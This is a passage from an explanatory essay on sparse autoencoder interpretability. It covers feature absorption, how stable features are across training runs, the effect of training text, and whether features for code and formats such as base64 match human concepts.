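The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature that was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. They call this "feature absorption".

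The penalty from the standard SAE formula shows why it happens. Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular directions **d**₀ and **d**₁ of length one, each with strength 1. On the word "short", both are present, so the activation vector is **d**₀ + **d**₁. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| Active features | Directions | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
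| "Starts with S" and "short" | **d**₀ and **d**₁ | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One combined feature | (**d**₀ + **d**₁)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

The combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training switches off "starts with S" whenever "short" is active. Training also favors the combined feature in a TopK SAE, because it uses one of the *K* places instead of two. In a small simulation with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found absorption only when one feature was never active without another. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered each of them perfectly.

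In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers checked that the first-letter information had moved to the "short" feature. This feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that represents "starts with S", setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented the first letter, but through a feature that a person reading the labels wouldn't check for it.

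Absorption appeared in every SAE tested in *A is for Absorption*, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't eliminate it. The tests concerned first letters, but code has many similar hierarchies, since every `for` loop is a loop and every `<div>` is a tag. A general feature for HTML tags could be inactive on `<div>` because a more specific feature has absorbed it.

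So when a feature misses some of the cases its label covers, the model may still represent all of them alike. The Arabic feature's gap at the prefix "al-", which another Arabic feature filled, looks like an example. Absorption would require the second feature to include the direction of the first, which Bricken and colleagues didn't test.

#### Too few or too many active features

The sparsity setting affects whether a feature tends to miss tokens it should fire on or fire on tokens it shouldn't. Chanin and colleagues compared first-letter features across Gemma Scope SAEs that differed in how many features were active on an average token. The first-letter features had high specificity and low sensitivity when few features were active, and the reverse when many were.

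The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best setting varied by letter. No single SAE feature, at any setting, performed as well as a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

The same model could appear to have a narrow feature for closing tags or a broad one for markup, depending on a number the researcher chose before training. It would be worth looking for a narrow code feature at two or three other values of that number before attributing it to the model.

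### Does the model represent every token in every context?

Some token-in-context features in large dictionaries are easy to justify. The word "die" is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, so it makes sense for a model to represent the two uses separately. The many features for "the", such as one for physics text and another for mathematical text, surprised Bricken and colleagues.

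The model may have a separate direction for each pair of token and context, which researchers call a local code. Or it may have one direction for "the" and another for physics, and use them together, which they call a compositional code. In the second case, the many features for "the" would come from the SAE. As in the calculation for "short", one feature for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features, so the SAE would tend to learn combined features even if the model had no combined directions.

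Bricken and colleagues nevertheless think that the model uses a local code to some extent, because it allows sharper predictions. In their one-layer model, features affect the output by adding to the logits. Suppose that "the" raises the logit of "Lagrangian" by *t* and that physics raises it by *p*, while a dedicated feature would raise it by *c*:

| Current token | Two separate features | One dedicated feature |
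|---|---|---|
| "the" in physics | *t* + *p* | *c* |
| "the" in a cookery book | *t* | 0 |
| Another word in physics | *p* | 0 |

Adding 6 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e⁶, or about 400. If the logit for "Lagrangian" has to rise by 6 after "the" in physics text, two separate features, one for "the" (*t*) and one for physics (*p*), could add 3 each. But then the odds of "Lagrangian" would also be about 20 times as high after every "the" in a cookery book and after every word except "the" in a physics paper. Reducing *t* would mean increasing *p* by the same amount. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text adds 6 there and nothing elsewhere.

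The argument is sound for a one-layer model, where almost nothing happens between the neurons and the logits. It is weaker for the middle layers of a large model, where an early layer can represent "the" and physics separately and a later layer can combine them. Even in a one-layer model, two general features could produce most of the effect and a dedicated feature could add a small correction.

Finding more token-in-context features in larger dictionaries doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. The feature for the opening bracket in HTML is somewhat better evidence for a local code, because it appeared in the smallest dictionary, which had the least room for combinations. Tag names are also very unlikely except after an opening bracket in HTML, so sharper predictions would be especially useful there.

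A direct test would compare the feature's direction with the sum of a bracket direction and an HTML direction. If the sum predicted tag names as well as the feature, a dedicated direction would be unnecessary.

### Do other models and other runs give the same features?

Bricken and colleagues compared their two one-layer models by matching each feature in A/1 to the feature in the second model whose activity was most similar on about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. The features they studied in most detail had higher correlations than average, with 0.91 for the Arabic feature and 0.92 for the Hebrew feature.

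These figures suggest that the features reflect something that training produces reliably, especially because the SAEs were trained on different text. But the comparison favours features a little, because each feature had about 4,000 candidates for its best match and each neuron had only 512. The closely studied features were also chosen because they were easy to analyse. Half of the features matched less well than the median of 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weaker matches may come from different ways of splitting the same feature, or from real differences between the two models.

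#### One model, several random starts

An SAE's random starting point affects which features it learns, even when everything else stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order. They paired up features from the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their encoder weights did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

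Some of the unshared features had clear labels. For example, one SAE had one feature for the abbreviated country name in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and another for common words in formal legal language, such as disclaimers and licensing terms. The second SAE's closest match to the legal feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, and its label described punctuation and short connecting words.

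In the one-layer model, a chain of features reproduces a licence phrase, but another training run of the dictionary might divide the phrase into different steps. The chain came from a large dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features between runs.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Similar features in two of these SAEs may therefore result partly from the shared seed.

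#### Which features reappear?

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual features by training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They then counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar direction. The average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of them. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

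| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The 2023 dictionaries used ReLU with a penalty, so their features probably depend less on the random start than those of a typical TopK SAE, but they also reconstruct activations less accurately. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

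Unstable features were mostly about surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in only 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active.

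A feature for a particular string of characters is therefore more likely than most to be a product of one run. This isn't true of every format feature, since the base64 feature appeared in multiple runs.

The individual directions of unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so these features aren't simply noise either. Similarly, two people can describe every position on a flat map even if one uses north and east and the other uses northeast and northwest.

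Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. If a group of code features behaves this way, the plane is in the model, but the individual features that an SAE finds in it depend on the run.

### The text used to train the SAE

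A direction that the model uses can be missing from an SAE's dictionary if the SAE was trained on too few examples of it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

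The feature for PLOS ONE references is active on 0.02% of tokens in the Pile, so an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens receives about 1.6 million examples. With 100 million tokens, it would receive 20,000. If the training text had no such references, the dictionary would have no feature for them, even if the language model did.

This matters for code because many SAEs are trained on web pages. Leask et al. and Korznikov et al. used OpenWebText, and Gerasimov et al. used FineWeb, another web collection. Both datasets probably contain much less code than the Pile. If a dictionary trained on them has few features for code, that is weak evidence about how the model represents code. An SAE trained on more code should use more of its dictionary for fine distinctions between kinds of code.

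None of these studies varied the share of code in the SAEs' training text to measure its effect. One could train SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using text with 1%, 10% or 50% code, and check which code features appear in all of them. Each mixture would need several random seeds, because otherwise a difference between two seeds could look like an effect of the data.

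## Are these human concepts or narrow format detectors?

The answer varies by feature. The error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes close to what programmers call an error, while the digit feature for base64 matches no concept that already had a name. Many other features match a named format, such as base64 itself.

The table applies the four tests for a human concept to eleven features. To pass all four, a feature must match an existing word, be active in the cases the word covers, generalise across surface forms, and have a fitting effect on the output. If the word names a format, the feature passes the third test if it ignores the differences that the word ignores. For example, a string is base64 whatever data it encodes, so a base64 feature should be active whatever the data is. "Unknown" means that the published results are not enough to decide, and a dash means that there is no word to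 compare the feature with.

| Feature | Word | Same cases | Across forms | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably a human concept. It covers misspelled names, division by zero and failed programs, but nobody has counted the errors it misses. |
| Function that adds | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Probably a human concept. It follows addition from one function to another, though the published examples all use a plus sign. |
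| Eye in a drawing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably a human concept with blurred edges. It links SVG, ASCII art and prose, but a similar feature in another model also responds to a dog's ears. |
| Position in a list | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Undecided. It ignores what the items contain, but it might follow a printed number. |
| Base64 string | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | A named format. It seems to cover whole strings and promotes more base64. |
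| DNA sequence | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | A named format. It matches the way biologists write DNA, but may not distinguish a gene from random letters. |
| Opening bracket in HTML | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | A named piece of notation. Any web developer would understand "the start of a tag". |
| PLOS ONE reference | Yes | No | No | No | A format detector. It links the abbreviation "pone" to a full stop, and nothing connects it with the journal. |
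| Base64 that encodes text | No | – | – | – | No existing name, but easy to describe. |
| One step of a licence phrase | No | – | – | – | Memorised wording. Lawyers have a term for the whole clause, but not for "FOR" in the middle of it. |
| Single digit in base64 | No | – | – | – | Not a human concept. The reason it suppresses further digits lies in the tokenizer. |

A feature for semicolons or base64 strings can match a human word and still be a format detector. The table has named features for meaning, and both named and unnamed features for form. It has no clear case of an unnamed feature for what code means or does. Such features may be rare, or researchers may seldom publish features they can't describe.

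The three features that do best come from much larger models than the one-layer model of 2023. This doesn't show that narrow detectors disappear as models grow, since researchers looking through millions of features tend to report the abstract ones.

### The case for human concepts

People designed code and markup, so many of the parts already have names. HTML, for example, had "tags" and "attributes" from early on, because people had to write down its rules and build programs to read it. A model that learns the patterns in such text will often learn distinctions that people have already named. The comparison with the parser supports this only partly, because the clusters from DeepSeek-Coder covered little more than a quarter of the parser's labels.

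A feature may also seem to have no name because the researcher doesn't know the word for it. The two features that alternate to produce `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE` follow a style that programmers call "screaming snake case". Programmers also call standard passages like the licence notice "boilerplate". In Evo 2, one feature is most active on the last base of an exon before an intron, a boundary that biologists call a donor site. Researchers should ask the people who work with that kind of text before deciding that a feature has no name.

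The fact that researchers have explained every feature they understand in human terms is weaker evidence than it seems, because an explanation that people can understand has to use human terms. Even the explanation of the digit feature uses the familiar ideas of a digit, a token and a base64 string. Features that nobody can explain also rarely become examples in a paper. Annotators found no meaning in some of BERT's clusters, and Dalvi and colleagues say BERT may have learned relations between words that people can't understand.

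### A description is not yet a concept

Researchers often define "concept" so broadly that the question becomes trivial. Peng and colleagues treat concepts as descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Something that ends in 'it'". Dalvi and colleagues count any meaningful group of words, including words that share a pair of letters. By these definitions, the digit feature represents a concept as soon as someone explains it. The definitions are convenient for research, but they don't distinguish concepts people already had from categories people can merely describe.

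It would be odd to say that passengers have a concept of trains that leave before noon from stations with seven letters in their names. Each part of this description is familiar, and anyone could sort a timetable by it, but no one has ever had a reason to group trains that way. The problem is this lack of use rather than novelty alone, since people immediately understand new combinations such as "wet keyboard".

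Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that when they argue that SAEs discover "unknown" concepts, they mean that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

By this standard, the feature for base64 that encodes text was only partly new. Programmers already knew that base64 can encode text, but the paper added evidence that a one-layer model appeared to track when it does. The digit feature was a fuller discovery because the category itself was new.

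The digit feature is a particularly clear case because its category depends on the tokenizer. People who read base64 don't see how it is tokenized, so even years of experience with it would not teach them this category. Only the engineers who build tokenizers might have had a word for it, and there is no sign that they did.

### Patterns that programmers recognise without a name

One reply is that skilled people also recognise many patterns they have never named, so the lack of a word doesn't show the lack of a concept. One such pattern is "eyJ", the usual start of base64-encoded JSON, a common format for data on the web. JSON usually starts with an opening brace (01111011 in binary), a quotation mark (00100010) and a letter, and every unaccented letter begins with 01. Base64 splits these bits into groups of six, giving 011110, 110010 and 001001, or 30, 50 and 9, which it writes as "e", "y"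 and "J".

Many web developers can tell without decoding it that a long string starting with "eyJ" contains JSON, because login tokens often look like this. They don't need a name for the category to do so. The feature for encoded text seems to do something similar.

Researchers who study how people read programs call such a cue a beacon. A standard example is a few lines that swap two array elements, which suggest to an experienced reader that the program is sorting something. A programmer can use that cue without having heard the term. Similarly, some chess players presumably noticed that one piece could attack two others before anybody called it a fork. Hewitt and colleagues describe how players developed shared terms such as "fork" and "pin" by playing, watching and discussing games.

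So requiring a word is too strict. A fairer test would be whether people in some community already group the cases in the same way, with or without a name. Base64 that encodes text might pass this test. The digit feature still fails, because readers can't see its pattern. The licence feature is less clear. A programmer who has scrolled past the notice hundreds of times may know how to complete "FITNESS FOR A", but most people would call that remembering a phrase rather than having a concept.

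The human evaluation by Tian and colleagues shows how one could test whether a feature matches a human concept. Annotators saw several texts that activated a feature, without a label for the feature, and judged how closely a new text resembled them. They rated 96% of the feature's other real examples as closely related or indistinguishable, and every text written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated. People can therefore often recognize what belongs in a group without being told what the group is.

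However, the annotators also accepted most of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature, so the category people infer from the examples can be broader than the set of texts that activates it. The researchers selected these texts because they had failed, so the result doesn't show how common the mismatch is. The same experiment on the encoded-text feature would use base64 strings and experienced web developers. If the developers accepted the strings that activate the feature and rejected the others, the lack of a word for the category would matter little.

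### How well do short descriptions capture features?

Researchers can't show every feature to a panel of experts, so they use labels from a language model and give each label an explanation score, which measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity. The experiments on random networks showed that a high score doesn't mean the model being studied learned the feature.

A feature's explanation score is also only weakly correlated with its sensitivity (0.24 in the study by Tian and colleagues). The correlation is low partly because the automated score makes errors. When the researchers read the examples themselves, they found most features with high sensitivity and low scores easy to interpret.

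Tian and colleagues also tried giving the model that wrote new texts an automatically generated description of the feature along with the examples, but the new texts then activated the feature less often. They think this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general. If so, a one-sentence description can convey a feature less accurately than a few examples do.

The sensitivity figures combine all kinds of text, so they can't show whether short descriptions work better or worse for code. The study's filters probably affected some code features more than others. To pass, a feature had to stay active on texts shortened to the active token and only ten tokens on either side. Of the 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed all the filters.

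A feature that represents what code does is more likely than most to need a long excerpt. For example, `bar` may be the name of a function that adds, but the definition that shows this may be several lines earlier. A feature for an opening bracket in HTML needs less context. The features that pass the filter may therefore include too many format detectors.

#### What the descriptions of code features look like

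Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, give examples of such descriptions for code and symbols. They took 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and asked GPT-5-mini to describe each one from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly.

Some features match a clear category. One responds to keyboard keys and shortcuts such as Ctrl, Alt and Shift, and another to declarations and types in graphics code written in C or C++. Other features have descriptions that list tokens with no obvious common element. One description includes the file ending "yml", the command "compile", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and summarizes them as short labels and identifiers in code and short nouns and adjectives in prose. No human category contains all of these, so the feature may be a mixture, or the tokens may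 share something that the labelling model's description leaves out.

Six other features have almost the same description: decorative symbols that mark menus, lists or headings. The SAE learned six directions, so the features may differ in ways the descriptions leave out. Web designers may have words for these differences, such as the one between a bullet and the arrow that opens a menu.

Some of the descriptions also have a problem that matters especially for markup. The prompt placed double angle brackets around the active token to mark it for GPT-5-mini, and several descriptions treat those brackets as part of the original text. One describes its feature as responding to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler list placeholder markers written as `<<>>` among the concepts they found, but at least some of these probably come from their own prompt. A label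 like this could easily mislead a researcher looking for features that respond to HTML tags.

#### Measuring meaning from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispute the assumption that every feature has a meaning to describe. Their method needs no example texts. In its main form, it examines the tokens with the highest logit weights. A feature counts as semantic if it passes three tests:

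1. The ten most promoted tokens have similar spellings.
2. The model's embeddings of those ten tokens are also similar.
3. The effect is concentrated on a few of the 100 most promoted tokens.

On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. A language model that judged the features without knowing the results mostly agreed with the classification. Liu and Deng also set semantic features to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In at least 88% of comparisons, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than did zeroing a non-semantic feature with an equally strong effect on the activations.

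The share of features that pass all three tests depends on the thresholds, so a quarter passing doesn't mean that a quarter are human concepts. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass all three. The pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied the threshold.

The tests also measure something other than meaning. One feature passes although the tokens it promotes, "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", share little besides a prefix. A feature for base64 would probably fail, even though programmers have a word for the format, because fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp" are spelled differently from one another. The addition feature could also fail if its effect appears only after later layers have used it.

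Liu and Deng suggest that many of the remaining features have a computational role. For example, a feature can change which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to, or make later tokens more likely to attend to its own token. In code, a feature that marks an open bracket might help the model locate that bracket when it writes the closing one. Describing the texts that activate such a feature, or listing the tokens it promotes, would miss most of what it does.

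### New words for machine concepts

If existing words fit badly, researchers could coin new ones, as Hewitt and colleagues propose. They expect humans and machines to differ even on concepts they seem to share, such as high-quality code.

A new word would also guard against reading too much into a feature. Researchers once called a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated fairly well with the sentiment of film reviews. Hewitt and colleagues would write the label with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ systematically from human sentiment. Calling the "code error" feature errorₘ would likewise remind readers that it also responds when a program deliberately reports failure, and that it may not respond to bugs that produce a plausible wrong answer.

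Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer phrase made of existing words may always be able to describe something new, but they consider such phrases too clumsy for regular use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

One test of this idea added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. The training data paired a preferred response with a rejected one, so the word came to mean whatever separated the two. In one case, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for long answers. The ordinary model never met the requested length in these tests, but many answers did when the prompt contained the new word.

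In that experiment, people taught the model a concept. Learning concepts from the model matters more for interpreting features, but there is less evidence that people can do it. Hewitt and colleagues trained another word on responses that Gemma had rated highly or poorly. When asked for a response that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive recipe for tiramisu. When asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused to give a recipe. Its average ratings for the two kinds of response were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The word seems to capture something about Gemma's preferences, but "effusive" and "refusal" already describe most of what the researchers learned from it.

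Under the proposal, a new word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues give the exact arrangement of chairs around a table as an example of something too precise to deserve a word. By this standard, most narrow format detectors don't deserve one either. Hardly anyone would need a word for a single digit in base64, and those who do can describe it in a sentence. A word for base64 that encodes text might be more useful, since people who search leaked files for passwords have a practical reason to notice it.

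Some machine concepts clearly meet this standard, but the best example comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters who didn't already have them. No feature for code or markup has been through a comparable test, in which programmers would learn a new category from examples and then write or read code better because of it.

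### Features that the model can put into words

A person can use a concept without being able to state it, and something similar may be true of a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) investigates the parts of a model's activations that are connected to words. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method, called the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. It estimates how a small change in the activation **h** at layer ℓ and token *t* shifts the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t*′:

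$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers many pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then by the output weights ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The J-space consists of the combinations of a few such word directions.

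In two of the examples, the model read non-prose text and the lens produced words describing what the text meant or did. The words showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading, and they gave the biological function of a protein written as a string of letters. These are single illustrations with no success rate, so they don't show how reliably the model recognises bugs or proteins.

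The lens is also limited to ranking tokens from the model's vocabulary, so its output always consists of existing words or pieces of words. It can't show that a model's concepts have human names, because it can't display any that don't. Even a concept with a familiar name may be hard to read from the lens if the name takes more than one token, as "snake case" does. At some positions, the researchers could make no sense of the highest-ranked tokens.

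The result most relevant to format concerns line length. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length in characters. When the model continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then replaced the representations of the numbers from 40 to 49 with those from 60 to 69. The model's answer changed to 65, but it still broke the line in the same place when continuing a passage.

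Results were similar across eleven passages. The model tracks line length, an ordinary human concept, but it doesn't use the representation connected to number words to predict where the line will break. Similarly, a typist can sense that a line is nearly full without counting characters. So even if a format feature matches a human word exactly, the model may use it without any connection to that word.

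This may be common for features that track format. Only a small fraction of the model's SAE features had directions aligned with the J-space, and most of the rest were what the researchers call low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features. Anthropic's summary of the work says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, such as writing fluently and grammatically.

Extending this to HTML tags or base64 would be a guess. The line-length experiment used short passages of text, and the tasks run with the J-space suppressed didn't include programming. One of them did involve decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Suppressing the J-space made the model much worse at this but hardly affected its judgements of whether sentences were grammatical. Recognising that a string is encoded might similarly be automatic even if decoding it is not, but nobody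 has tested this for base64.

### Does training on human text produce human concepts?

Most of a language model's training text comes from people, so a model might need to learn the writers' concepts to predict it well. Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless expect some differences between human and model concepts to remain as models grow. They predict that people will still be unable to explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack.

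Non-prose features count against the strict version of the thesis. The digit feature matches no human concept, even though it developed in a model trained on documents that people had collected. Training rewards learning anything that improves prediction, including side effects of the tokenizer. A weaker version, that features tend to reflect whatever process produced the text, is more plausible. A programmer's intentions and the rules of the language determine what comes next in a function, so learning about errors and addition helps a model predict code. An encoding algorithm determines what comes next in base64, so the most useful features there concern the alphabet and the tokens.

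Models seem able to learn human concepts without training on human language. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, yet it has features that match exons and introns. These features may match biologists' divisions because those divisions exist in the genome. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers have found that its activations track human concepts such as king safety, along with others that were new to grandmasters. In both cases, though, researchers often started from a list of human concepts and looked for matches, which misses most of the concepts that humans don't share.

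An experiment on code could separate the effects of human language from those of the code's structure. Researchers could train one model on ordinary programs and another on the same programs with the comments removed and every name replaced by a random string. The altered programs would still run. If features for errors and for functions that add appeared in both models, the structure of code would be enough to produce them. If they appeared only in the model trained on the ordinary programs, that would suggest that human language supplies the concepts.

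Stronger evidence against the thesis would be a feature that reappeared in almost every SAE, strongly affected the model's predictions, and remained unpredictable to experts even after they had studied many examples. Anyone who knows how the tokenizer works can understand the digit feature in a few minutes, so it doesn't meet this standard. Features that nobody has explained yet don't meet it either, because many of them may be products of the SAE and few people have spent much time trying to explain them.
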